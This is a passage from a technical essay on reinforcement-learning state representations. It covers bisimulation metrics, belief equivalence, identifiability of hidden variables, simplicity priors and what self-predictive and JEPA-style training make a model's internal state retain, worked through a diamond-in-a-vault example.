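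The bound allows an agent to merge states that are close together without changing their estimated values much. It is exact when the owner rewards the agent for the diamond, since "in" is worth 3.57 and "out" is worth nothing. But distant states can also have the same value. If the owner rewards the agent for the picture, an agent in any of the four states can cover the camera at once and collect 0.9 per step forever, so every state is worth 9. The distance between "out, uncovered" and either covered state is still 8. The distance is this large because the formula takes the maximum over all actions, including "look", which would lose the agent 0.8 on every step and which a sensible agent would not choose there.

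Some later versions of the metric compare states only under the policy the agent follows. Under the policy "always cover", every state earns 0.9 per step, so all four states merge into one. An agent that has settled on this policy could lose track of both the diamond and the camera without losing any reward.

Computing these distances exactly is slow. In tests by Ferns, Castro and colleagues, the exact method took 41 seconds on a grid world with 36 states and γ = 0.9, and failed on one with 100. Estimating each distribution from ten samples worked on all their problems and produced merged models that were almost as good. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that computing the metric reduces to the better-known problem of planning in a world where the transition probabilities are only known to lie within certain sets. Zurek and colleagues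 recast the problem as a game, and a standard method for solving games then converged in far fewer rounds than applying the formula repeatedly.

The MICo distance is a variant that takes less computation because it skips the search for the best shipping plan and compares next states drawn independently from the two distributions. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* that a state can then have a positive distance from itself, because two independent futures from the same state can differ. In the vault with a reward for the diamond, "in" is about 2.43 away from itself. In practice, neural networks that learn from this distance approximate a corrected version, which subtracts the average of the two states' self-distances. The corrected distance between "in" and "out" is 2.36, which is less than the 3.57 difference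 in their values, so the simple bound on values no longer holds. Castro, Kastner and colleagues prove a weaker bound with an extra term that grows with the randomness of the rewards.

### Small errors over a long future

The discounted metric changes smoothly when the probabilities in the model change, so it avoids the brittleness of exact bisimulation, partly by giving little weight to the distant future. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies the undiscounted case. Its systems have no actions or rewards, but every state has a visible label. Two copies of a system, one started in each of two states, can be run together in different ways, and the distance between the states is the lowest achievable probability that the copies ever show different labels.

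One of their examples compares a fair coin with one that may be slightly biased, each tossed for ever. The distance between them is 0 if the bias is exactly zero and 1 for any other bias, however small. This is because, over an endless run, the lead of tails over heads keeps changing sign for a fair coin but grows without limit for a coin biased towards tails.

The same thing can happen in the vault. Suppose the camera is noiseless, the agent only ever looks, and there is no thief. The camera shows a diamond forever in both covered states, so they are bisimilar. Now suppose the cover has a one-in-a-million chance of falling off at each step. When it eventually falls off, the camera will show a diamond in one case and an empty vault in the other. The undiscounted distance therefore rises from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each diamond picture, the discounted distance is only about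 0.00009, on a scale that goes up to 10. Merging the two states because this distance is small would barely affect predictions of discounted reward, but it would erase the difference in what the camera eventually shows.

Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if two copies of the system, one started in each state and run together in a suitable way, are certain to reach the same state without ever showing different labels. Small errors in the probabilities then have little time to matter before the copies meet. Copies started in the two covered states meet only if there is a thief, who eventually steals the diamond in both cases. With the thief, the unreliable cover changes the distance by only a few parts in a million. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the distance between bisimilar states stays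 small under small errors if and only if the states are robustly bisimilar. It also gives a similar condition for states that are not bisimilar, and an efficient way to check both conditions.

The difference can be large in practice. In the 2025 tests, a model of the anonymous communication protocol Crowds had 111,294 states. Ordinary bisimulation reduced it to 81 states and robust bisimulation to 38,770. In nine of the 13 model families tested, however, the two methods merged the same states.

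Removing the discount from the reward-based metric can also make distances infinite. If the owner pays for the diamond, the undiscounted distance between "in" and "out" is 5, the expected number of steps for which the diamond earns its reward. If the owner pays for the picture, an agent that keeps looking earns 0.8 less per step in "out, uncovered" than in a covered state, and the total difference grows without limit. Zurek and colleagues define the distance as the value of a game in which a challenger picks actions to expose differences in reward and a matcher tries to keep the two copies together. This definition gives a unique distance even without a discount. They also identify conditions under which the distance is finite, mostly by showing that the matcher can force the copies to meet.

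### Comparing a model with the world

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the discounted metric to states of two different MDPs with the same actions. It shows that the distance between two states still limits how much their values can differ. If one MDP is a model and the other is the world it is supposed to describe, the metric can measure how wrong the model is for a given task.

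The earlier two-state model of the vault leaves out the cover. If the owner pays for the picture, the model's "out" state is at a distance of 8 from the real "out, uncovered" state, and their values also differ by 8. The model predicts a payment of 0.1 per step whatever the agent does, for a total of 1, while an agent in the real vault could cover the camera and earn a total of 9.

If the owner pays according to whether the diamond is there, the distance is zero, because the model has the right reward for each state and the right chance of theft, and the metric compares only these. The same model gave the diamond far too high a probability once the camera was covered. These results are consistent because an agent that can see the diamond doesn't need to know about the camera. The camera matters when an agent has to infer the diamond from pictures, and the relevant comparison for that agent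 is between beliefs.

### States with the same record

Bisimulation and comparing records of what happens can give different answers about whether two states are the same. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) calls two states trajectory equivalent if every sequence of actions gives the same distribution over records from both. Whether two states meet this definition depends on what the record includes. If it includes the identity of each state, trajectory equivalence is stricter than bisimulation, but only because two exact copies of the same system would count as different when their states have different names.

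A more useful record lists the reward at each step and the reward class of each state, meaning the group of states that share its immediate rewards. Castro and colleagues prove that bisimilar states have the same distribution over these records. Bisimilar states enter each bisimulation class with equal probability, and each reward class is made up of whole bisimulation classes, so bisimilar states also enter each reward class with equal probability. The next states are again bisimilar, so the same argument applies to every later step.

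The converse is false. Their counterexample has a single action and two starting states, both with reward 0:

- From s, the world moves to t₁ or t₂ with equal probability. State t₁ always leads to a state that gives reward 1 for ever, and t₂ to a state that gives reward 2 for ever.
- From s′, the world always moves to t′. From there, it moves with equal probability to a state that gives reward 1 for ever or to one that gives reward 2 for ever.

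States t₁, t₂ and t′ all give reward 1, so the record from either s or s′ is 0, then 1, then an endless run of ones or of twos with equal probability. But s and s′ are not bisimilar, because either run can still follow t′, while t₁ and t₂ each allow only one. Similarly, suppose one burglar tosses a coin on Monday to decide whether to break in on Wednesday, and another tosses it on Tuesday. Someone who sees only whether there was a break-in can never tell the two burglars apart, but the world already differs on Monday night, when only the first burglar has decided.

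Castro and colleagues show that repeating the comparison until the classes stop changing gives exactly the classes of bisimulation. Each round puts states with different records into separate classes, which then replace the reward classes in the record for the next round. No fixed number of rounds is enough for every system, since larger versions of the counterexample require more rounds.

### Bisimulation between beliefs

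An agent that can't see the state, and only receives the rewards or some equivalent signal, is in the position of the person waiting for Wednesday. After one step from s, its belief is half t₁ and half t₂. After one step from s′, it is certain of t′. These are different beliefs about different states, but they give the same predictions. Whether bisimulation distinguishes them depends on how one defines it for beliefs, and Castro and colleagues consider two definitions. Both require equivalent beliefs to give the same distribution of rewards and the same probability of each observation, for every action. They differ in what they require of the next belief:

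- Under strong belief bisimulation, the two updated beliefs must be equivalent after each action and each observation.
- Under weak belief bisimulation, the total probability of moving into each class of beliefs must be the same, but the class need not go with the same observation.

The weak definition, which looks like a direct translation of bisimulation for MDPs, doesn't capture how the present reading is related to future ones. Suppose that in one system a red light is always followed by a bell and a green light by a buzzer, while in another, red is always followed by the buzzer and green by the bell. Before a light comes on, both systems give each light probability 0.5, and both have probability 0.5 of moving to a belief that expects the bell. Under the weak definition, the two systems are therefore equivalent, even though "red, then bell" has probability 0.5 in one and 0 in the other.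 Castro and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that weakly bisimilar beliefs need not be trajectory equivalent.

Strong belief bisimulation does coincide with trajectory equivalence, where the record now contains rewards and observations. If two beliefs give the same probability to every record, they agree on the first step. The probability of what follows a given first observation is the probability of the whole record divided by that of the first step, so the updated beliefs also agree on every later record. Conversely, strongly bisimilar beliefs agree on the first step and lead to strongly bisimilar beliefs, so they agree on records of any length.

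The two notions differ for states but coincide for beliefs because a belief has only one possible successor for each action and observation. From s, the world could move to t₁ or t₂ with nothing in the record to show which, but the belief simply becomes "half t₁, half t₂". Whatever the record leaves open stays inside the belief, and bisimulation between beliefs does not depend on it. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses the same fact for systems without actions, where two probability distributions are bisimilar exactly when they produce the same sequences of labels.

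Bisimulation therefore distinguishes two beliefs only when their predictions about observations and rewards differ. If the rewards depend only on the observations, two beliefs are strongly bisimilar exactly when they give every test the same probability, and so correspond to the same predictive state. Castro and colleagues suggest using core tests to check the equivalence.

A reward for the diamond can distinguish two beliefs that predict the same observations, but only because the definition of strong bisimilarity compares expected rewards directly. In the vault without a scale, beliefs of 0.64 and 0.41 that a covered diamond is in place give the same probabilities for all future pictures. They are strongly bisimilar if the owner rewards the agent for the picture, but not if the owner rewards it for the diamond, because they then imply different expected rewards on the next step. The agent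 never receives this reward as evidence, because the belief update in the definition uses only actions and observations.

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) extends belief bisimulation from a single system to a comparison between two processes, such as an agent's model and its environment. By this standard, a three-state model of the vault ("in, uncovered", "out, uncovered" and "covered") matches the four-state vault perfectly if pictures are the only readings and the only source of reward. The model's "covered" state doesn't specify whether the diamond is in or out. Adding a scale would break the match, because the three-state model can't reproduce the falling probability of a heavy reading.

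## Does good prediction single out one world?

If two models of the vault give every test the same probability at the start, they also give every test the same probability after any history, because the first row of the system-dynamics matrix determines all the others. No data can therefore favour either model. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. Here that ratio is always 1, so someone who starts out thinking that one model is ten times as likely as the other will still think so after a million pictures.

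Singh and colleagues count anything that generates the matrix as a model of the system, so one system can have many perfect models. Some differ by merging. If a difference in the world never shows up in any test, a model can leave it out, or include it in almost any form, without predicting worse. Others differ by relabelling. They carry the same information about the hidden state but use permuted names or different coordinates, so the data can't determine which variable stands for what.

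### Three stories about a thief

In the vault with only "look" and "cover", the two covered states are merged. In the original model, a thief takes the diamond with probability 0.2 at each step, whether or not the camera is covered. Two rival models differ from it only on steps that begin with the camera covered. On those steps, the thief never takes the diamond in one rival and always takes it in the other.

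After two "cover" actions, the probability that the diamond is in is 0.51 under the original model, 0.66 if the thief never strikes behind the cover, and 0 if the thief always succeeds there. All three models assign a probability of 0.9 to the next picture showing the diamond. They also assign the same probabilities to every other test, because they differ only in what happens behind the fake picture, and no available action removes it.

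Rivals like these exist for any system. *Revelations* (2024), which studies when a POMDP's signals reveal its state, includes a proof in which two parallel copies of the state space produce exactly the same signals, so nothing can show which copy is actual. Nobody has a reason to care which copy it is, unlike in the vault example, where the owner cares about the diamond.

Adding the scale separates the three stories. If the owner covers the camera once and then uses the scale, the probability of "heavy" is 0.51 in the original model, 0.66 if the thief never strikes behind the cover, and 0 if the thief always succeeds. A single heavy reading therefore rules out the thief who always succeeds. Ten heavy readings in a row multiply the odds of the thief who never strikes behind the cover, relative to the original model, by almost 10.

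### Which variable is the diamond?

With the scale in place, no two states are merged, but they can still be relabelled. Suppose one model stores a bit d, which is 1 if the diamond is present, and a bit c, which is 1 if the camera is covered. Another model stores c and a different bit e, which is 1 if exactly one of d and c is 1.

| Hidden state | d | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| In, uncovered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
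| Out, uncovered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In, covered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Out, covered | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bits c and e identify the hidden state just as well as d and c do. If we rewrite the second model's transition and observation probabilities to match, it makes exactly the same predictions as the first. But neither of its bits alone represents the diamond, which is present whenever c and e differ. Someone who correctly identified the cover bit and assumed the other bit represented the diamond would be right whenever the camera was uncovered and wrong whenever it was covered.

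Predictive states have the same freedom, because two perfect models of the same system can use different core tests. More generally, multiplying the state by any invertible matrix leaves every prediction unchanged, as long as the multiplication is undone inside the update.

*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that, in a hidden Markov model, the distribution of three consecutive observations determines the transition probabilities and each state's observation distribution, except for how the states are labeled. The theorem requires, among other things, that no state's observation distribution is a weighted sum of the others. Two states with the same observation distribution violate this condition.

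Knowledge about the world can sometimes determine the labels. In the vault with a scale, someone who knows that a stolen diamond never comes back can look for a permanent change that sometimes begins during a "look". Only theft fits, since covering the camera requires the action "cover". This doesn't work if the world is symmetric. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) points out that if permuting the hidden states leaves their behaviour unchanged, permuting the observation distributions in the same way gives the same model. For example, suppose a diamond moves between a left and a right drawer with probability 0.2 at each step, and a lamp glows mostly when the diamond is in one of them. No record of the lamp, however long, would be enough to identify that drawer.

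Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, encounters the labelling problem while designing agents whose goals are about the world rather than their observations. The agent learns its own model, so the designer can't name a variable in that model in advance. Hibbard proposes that the designer provide a specification, such as a text description or a set of images, for the agent to match against structures in the learned model. Hibbard concedes that this builds in assumptions about the world and that the specification may match nothing. In the vault it could also match the wrong thing, since a set of diamond photographs fits "the camera shows a diamond" at least as well as it fits the diamond itself.

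### Conditions that keep states apart

Adding sensors and actions separates merged states only if it makes possible a test whose result has different probabilities in those states. A second camera that sees the same fake picture doesn't help. A scale can help, but "in" and "out" are merged again whenever the camera is covered and a thief has left a brick on the scale, like the rock that stood in for the sandwich.

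A learner may never find a test that distinguishes two models, even when one exists. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a combination lock in which the right action at each step keeps the lock in a "good" state, and one wrong action puts it in a "bad" state for the rest of the run. The learner can't tell the two states apart until the last step. With two actions and 29 moves there are about 537 million sequences, and only one opens the lock. Two models with different combinations make different predictions for some sequences, but almost all the data a learner could collect would fit both.

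Reinforcement learning theorists have stated conditions that rule out such cases. Let O be the matrix of observation probabilities, with one column for each hidden state.

- A POMDP is weakly revealing, in the definition that Liu and colleagues use, if there is some α > 0 such that ‖Ox‖₂ ≥ α‖x‖₂ for every list of numbers x, one for each state. This is the full-rank condition with a margin. A multi-step version replaces O with the probabilities of several successive observations under each sequence of actions.
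- A POMDP is observable, according to Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, if there is some γ > 0 such that ‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁ for any two beliefs b and b′. The double bars with subscript 1 add up absolute differences. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = ½.
- In a block process, each observation can come from only one hidden state. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, gave this old assumption its name.
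- In an m-step decodable process, the last m observations and the actions between them determine the present hidden state. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, give the example of a robot with a camera. One image may show where the robot is, but it takes several to show how fast it is moving. A block process is the case m = 1.

The first two conditions compare beliefs because comparing single states isn't enough. Suppose three states show a diamond with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Any two of these states give different predictions, but a belief split evenly between the first and third gives a diamond probability 0.5, the same as the second state. Golowich and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about computation, that planning stays hard if the only guarantee is that any two states give different predictions.

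These definitions assume that every step gives the same kind of reading, so we suppose that the scale, when there is one, gives a reading at every step along with the camera.

| Condition | Camera only | Camera and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly revealing or observable in one step | No | No |
| Weakly revealing over several steps | No, however many | Yes, with two |
| Block | No | No |
| m-step decodable | No, for any m | No, for any m |

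With only a camera, every condition fails because the two covered states produce the same pictures forever. The failures in the last column have a different cause. While the diamond is in the vault, the scale reads heavy and the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.9, whether or not it is covered. The cover makes a difference only after a theft, when the scale reads light and an uncovered camera usually shows an empty vault. The possibility of a theft on the next step is enough for the two-step condition, but not for decodability, since a long run of heavy readings leaves open whether the camera was covered from the start. The owner might not mind, because the conditions concern the whole hidden state, while the owner only wants to know whether the diamond is there, which the scale shows at once.

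The word "weakly" also matters, because the two-step condition still holds, with a much smaller α, for a poor scale that reads heavy with probability 0.51 if the diamond is in the vault and 0.49 if it is out. Telling those two probabilities apart with 95% reliability takes nearly 7,000 weighings, but the diamond lasts only five steps on average. A learner with records of many separate runs could therefore work out how the vault behaves and still have almost no idea whether the diamond was there on any given run.

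Some conditions with similar names don't separate states. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call a POMDP ρ-decodable if someone who sees only the present observation can guess the hidden state with a success rate of at least ρ, whatever the state is. The vault with only a camera meets this condition with ρ = 0.32, even though three of its four states give identical readings at each moment, because a guess can be right by chance. The condition is enough to prove that an algorithm can find nearly optimal plans in much less than exponential time. In their setting, however, the reward depends only on observations, so an agent rewarded for what the camera shows doesn't need to locate the diamond.

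Golowich and colleagues defend their condition partly by arguing that people often can't change how a system behaves but can install more or better sensors. This is good advice for the owner of a vault, but the owner can't learn from it, or from the data, whether the existing sensors are enough. The learning algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose starts from the set of weakly revealing models with a given number of states and keeps those that make the data likely. With only a camera, the true four-state model isn't weakly revealing, so the algorithm excludes it before seeing any data. If the algorithm looks for three states, it can find the model that treats "covered" as a single state. That model meets the two-step condition and predicts perfectly, but its success is not evidence that the vault has only three states.

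The conditions also don't settle the labels. Du and colleagues' program learns to predict the previous state and action from the present image. Images from the same hidden state lead to the same prediction, so the program can sort images into clusters if different states tend to have different predecessors. Their theorem guarantees a one-to-one match between the clusters and the true states, but it doesn't determine which cluster is "in", even under the block assumption, which rules out any fake that looks exactly like the real thing.

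### The shortest program

When tests can't decide between models, a learner might prefer the simplest. The best-known formal version of this idea is Solomonoff induction. Demski and Garrabrant describe its prior as the distribution of outputs from a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, fed a series of coin flips. Each program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs get most of the weight, and the learner discards or downweights programs that fail to match the readings. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the method as an account of inductive reasoning in general, and Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers now regularly use it to help explain deep learning.

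One argument holds that a preference for simplicity leads a predictive model to represent a world. Pictures from a real camera contain many regularities. For example, shadows move together, and things that pass behind a door come out the other side. A program that listed these regularities one by one would be very long. A shorter program might simulate a room and then compute what a camera at a certain place in it would show. If the simulation takes W bits and the rule linking world to sensor takes B bits, simplicity favors this program whenever W + B is less than the length of the list. A second sensor strengthens the case, because the simulation needs only one more linking rule while the list needs a new set of regularities.

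In the vault example, simplicity favours the original thief over the two rivals, since each rival needs an extra clause about covered cameras. It is less clear whether simplicity favours keeping the diamond in the model. If the model is a program, it may take an extra instruction to stop simulating the thief once the camera is covered, so the shortest program might keep track of the diamond even though this doesn't improve its predictions. If the model is a table of probabilities, the three-state version is shorter because it has fewer entries.

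That is a small case of the general objection that program length depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice of universal machine a big open question, with no answer in sight. The usual defence is a theorem that changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, whatever the data. For prediction this is a good defence. Suppose that the thief never strikes behind the cover, but that the program for this story is 10 bits longer than the original, so that the odds against it start at 1,024 to 1. With the scale, 31 heavy readings in a row are enough to overturn those odds, but without it they never change. In a language where the original program is 10 bits longer, the odds without the scale stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the story. The constant is therefore harmless only where data can eventually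 outweigh it, which is impossible for merged models.

The linking rule makes the program longer. Picking out one camera from a million places and one starting moment from a million takes about 40 bits, and describing how light becomes pixels takes more. A predictor that works directly on the readings doesn't need those 40 bits. And since only the total length counts, a program can shift complexity between its world and its linking rule. At one extreme, the "world" is just a counter and the linking rule contains everything about the pictures. The shortest program need not divide at the point where a person would separate the vault from the camera.

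Real predictors also have limited computing power. Nothing that fits inside the world can run Solomonoff induction, or even store a complete description of its surroundings, so the true program is not among the hypotheses a real predictor considers. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian predictor still does almost as well as the best of its hypotheses, with a total loss that is higher by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. But this guarantee covers only predictions, and they warn that estimates of hidden variables may be bad. A limit on running time also gives a predictor a reason not to track the diamond. Simulating a thief behind a cover takes computation at every step and never improves a forecast, so a predictor short of time would do better to leave the thief out.

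I think the simplicity argument gives us good reason to expect some model of a room, but little reason to expect a model of anything the room's sensors can't detect.

### Underdetermination in science

Philosophers of science call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen takes an example from Newton, who held that the centre of the solar system is at rest in absolute space. A theory that gives it any constant velocity instead predicts exactly the same observable motions, so this is a case of merging. Van Fraassen concludes that to accept a theory, a scientist need only believe its claims about observable things. Many physicists go further and deny that absolute velocity exists. The owner of the vault can't do the same with the diamond, because it is an ordinary object that anyone could see by walking round the cover,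 even though a predictor with one camera can't observe it.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue in "Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination" (1991) that theories that are equivalent now may not remain so, because what counts as observable changes as instruments improve. This happens to the three thieves when the scale arrives. They add that evidence can support a theory without being one of its consequences. Records from other vaults, some with scales, might show that thieves ignore covers. That would be a good reason to favour the original model here, though no picture from this vault could provide it. This reasoning assumes that thieves behave alike in different vaults, and a learner would have to start with that assumption or learn it from other data.

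Relabelling resembles a puzzle from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Similarly, the bit e matches "in" while the camera is uncovered and "out" once it is covered. "Green" and "grue" lead to different predictions after the date, whereas a model with e predicts the same as a model with d. Goodman also pointed out that "green" looks as contrived to someone who starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as "grue" does to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Likewise, d is a combination of c and e just as much as e is a combination of c and d. Goodman's solution was that people rightly prefer the words they have already used in successful predictions. Camera and scale readings contain no record of those words, so someone has to supply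 them.

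## What does training force a model's state to contain?

What a model stores depends partly on what its designers train it to predict. Some models predict their next sensor reading, while others predict rewards, the value of actions or their own next internal state, and never produce a reading. To compare these objectives, researchers usually suppose that training succeeds perfectly and work out which histories the internal state must distinguish. This gives only the minimum the state must contain, since a perfectly trained model can always store more.

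### From observations down to values

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, bring many older methods into one scheme. They treat a model as an encoder, which turns the history h into an internal state z. The state can meet several conditions, each of which must hold for every history and every action a:

- Observation prediction: z and a determine the probabilities of the next observation.
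- Recurrence: z, a and the next observation determine the next internal state.
- Self-prediction: z and a determine the probabilities of the next internal state.
- Reward prediction: z and a determine the expected reward.
- Value prediction: z and a determine Q*(h, a), the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

Observation prediction and recurrence together imply self-prediction, because z gives the probability of each next observation, and each observation leads to a known next state. Self-prediction and reward prediction together imply value prediction, because the model can compute expected rewards any number of steps ahead from z alone. Neither implication holds in reverse. Recurrence holds for networks that update a running state but not for transformers, which most language models use, because transformers process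 the earlier inputs again at each step.

The vault example shows that a state can store little and still be enough to predict value. Suppose the owner pays 1 for each diamond picture, with a discount factor of 0.9. Covering the camera is always the best action and is worth 9. Looking once and covering afterwards is worth p + 8.1, where p is the chance that the look shows a diamond. A state that stores only p is therefore enough to predict every value correctly. But p is 0.74 both when the diamond is certainly in the vault with the camera uncovered, and when there is a 0.8 chance that the camera is covered and a 0.2 chance that the diamond is out and the camera uncovered. After one diamond picture, the chance of another is 0.72 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A state that stores only p is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict the next state.

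Ni and colleagues also prove that value prediction and self-prediction together imply reward prediction. The expected reward is the value of the action minus the discounted value of what follows:

R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) ]

For a look in the vault, this gives p + 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = p. A model trained on values and on its own next state therefore doesn't need a separate reward model.

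The hierarchy holds for a fixed reward, but the choice of reward can matter more than the level. If the owner pays for the diamond instead of the picture, every action is worth 3.57 times the probability that the diamond is present. Even value prediction then requires the state to keep that probability behind the cover, where observation prediction alone would let the state discard it. Someone therefore has to find out during training whether the diamond was there. Ni and colleagues assume that rewards are unavailable to the agent when it acts, so this information is needed only during training.

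### Collapse

If a model's internal state never changes, the model can predict that state perfectly without having learned anything, a failure that researchers call collapse. The model can't make rewards easier to predict in this way, because they come from outside it.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to explain why many practical systems avoid collapse anyway. In their simplified setting, the learner sees the world's state s and assigns it a short list of numbers, z(s). A matrix P predicts the list for the next state s′, and training reduces the average of

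‖P z(s) − z(s′)‖²

Two features of the training procedure prevent collapse. First, training updates the matrix P much faster than the lists, so P is always the best predictor for the current lists. Second, when training adjusts the lists to reduce the error, it treats z(s′) as a fixed target, a technique called a stopped gradient.

This works because the best linear predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the numbers it predicts from. We can treat each number in the list as a vector with one entry for every state of the world. Each small training step then moves the vectors at right angles to all their current positions. This leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged, so vectors that start out different can't become the same. When Tang and colleagues removed either feature in simulations of 100 random worlds, the vectors began to line up.

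Avoiding collapse doesn't determine what the state keeps. Under stronger assumptions, including that each transition is as likely as its reverse, Tang and colleagues show that training tends towards the most predictable features of the world. Suppose a diamond moves between two drawers with probability 0.2 at each step, and a switch flips with probability 0.4. The correlation between one step and the next is 0.6 for the diamond's position and 0.2 for the switch's. If the state has room for only one of them, the objective favours the diamond's position. If the switch instead flipped with probability 0.95, the objective would favour the switch, since something that almost always changes is easy to predict. The theorem doesn't cover the vault, because a stolen diamond never comes back and so theft is not as likely as its reverse.

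A second remedy is to make the model predict something else as well. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this for the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the internal representation of missing or later data instead of the data itself. (*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes a probabilistic version of JEPA as a neural form of predictive state, although it predicts future representations, while the original predictive state predicted observations.) Yu and colleagues add an auxiliary task, such as computing the reward from the internal state. If the world is deterministic, and the model performs this task and predicts its own next state without error, then any two observations that are not bisimilar have different internal states. Bisimilarity is defined here with the auxiliary task in place of the reward.

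If two observations had the same internal state, the model would give the same answer to the auxiliary task for both. It would also predict the same next state for both after any given action, so its answers would agree at every later step. The two observations would therefore be bisimilar.

Yu and colleagues tested this with images of zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and the reward is 1 at a single count. Although the reward has only two values, the internal states formed nine clusters, one for each count, because different counts are different distances from the rewarded one. All images collapsed into one cluster when the model was trained with self-prediction alone, and the states formed about three groups with reward alone. A decoder could not recover the objects' colours or positions from the nine clusters, but could partly recover them when the auxiliary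 task was based on a random function of the whole image.

This guarantee covers only differences that the model must keep. The theorem allows the clusters to spread into large blobs, as they sometimes did during training, and the published plots show the clusters at their most compact. The theorem also treats each observation as a complete state. Two identical pictures of a covered vault count as one observation, so no auxiliary task computed from the picture can separate them.

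### When a JEPA recovers the hidden variables

Keeping two states apart is a weaker property than representing them in a usable form. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a stronger result for LeJEPA, a version that prevents collapse by pushing the internal states towards a standard Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in every direction. Their world has N hidden variables s, such as position and brightness, and an unknown function g turns these into readings x = g(s). They make three general assumptions:

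- The variables are independent, and each changes independently of the others.
- The variables have the same distribution at both of the moments compared.
- Each variable's next value is a function of its present value plus independent noise.

The main theorem also assumes that the variables are Gaussian and that they change according to

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's values at the two moments. LeJEPA has no separate predictor. It receives pairs of readings and makes their internal states as close as possible on average, subject to the Gaussian constraint. The theorem states that the loss reaches its minimum only when z = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The internal state then contains every hidden variable, and its changes follow the same law as the world's.

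The proof splits each number in the internal state into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. For Gaussian variables, the part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between the two moments. If ρ is 0.9, the correlations are 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and 0.73 for the cubic part. Since the constraint fixes the total variance, making the two internal states close means making them highly correlated. Any variance in a nonlinear part lowers the correlation, so the best solution is linear, and the only linear maps the constraint allows are rotations and reflections.

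The rotation remains ambiguous because every rotation fits the training data equally well. If the two hidden variables are position and brightness, for example, the internal state might hold their sum and difference, each divided by √2, rather than either variable itself. This is a case of relabelling, and a person with some labelled examples can recover the original variables with a linear decoder. The rotation does not harm planning if plans are scored only by distances, as when a robot must reach a goal.

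Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds that satisfy the three general assumptions, the best solutions are all linear only if the variables are Gaussian. In other worlds, the most predictable function of a variable still rises steadily with it, but it stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others. Small imperfections in training do limited damage. If the loss is within δ of its minimum and the covariance of the internal states is off by ε, the mean squared error of the recovered variables is at most

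D + (ε + D)², where D = δ ÷ (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, this is 0.11, compared with a variance of 1 for each variable.

The internal state also has to be large enough. In an experiment with eight hidden variables, encoders with fewer than eight outputs recovered as many variables as they had outputs and lost most of the rest. Which variables survive in general is an open question. More basically, the encoder must be able to undo g, so the readings must determine every hidden variable, which they don't when the camera is covered.

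### Adding actions

The LeJEPA theorem has no actions, so it can't show that a model knows what its actions do. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend it to a world that changes according to

s′ = As + Ba + noise

where the matrix A gives the effect of the present state and B the effect of the action. The readings must again determine s, and the states, actions and noise must all be Gaussian. The model predicts its next internal state from its present one and the action. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation, and also recovers As + Ba, the average next state, if two conditions hold.

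Training favors simple features over complicated ones if the smallest eigenvalue of R, the covariance matrix of As + Ba, is larger than the square of the largest. When there are no actions and the variables change separately, this means that the lowest correlation between a variable's successive values must exceed the square of the highest. Suppose position has a correlation of 0.9 and brightness 0.5. The square of the position then has a correlation of 0.81. A model that only had to keep its two numbers uncorrelated and equally variable would do best to store position and its square, losing brightness. The full Gaussian constraint rules out that pair, and in experiments the errors changed smoothly as the condition began to fail, so the condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary.

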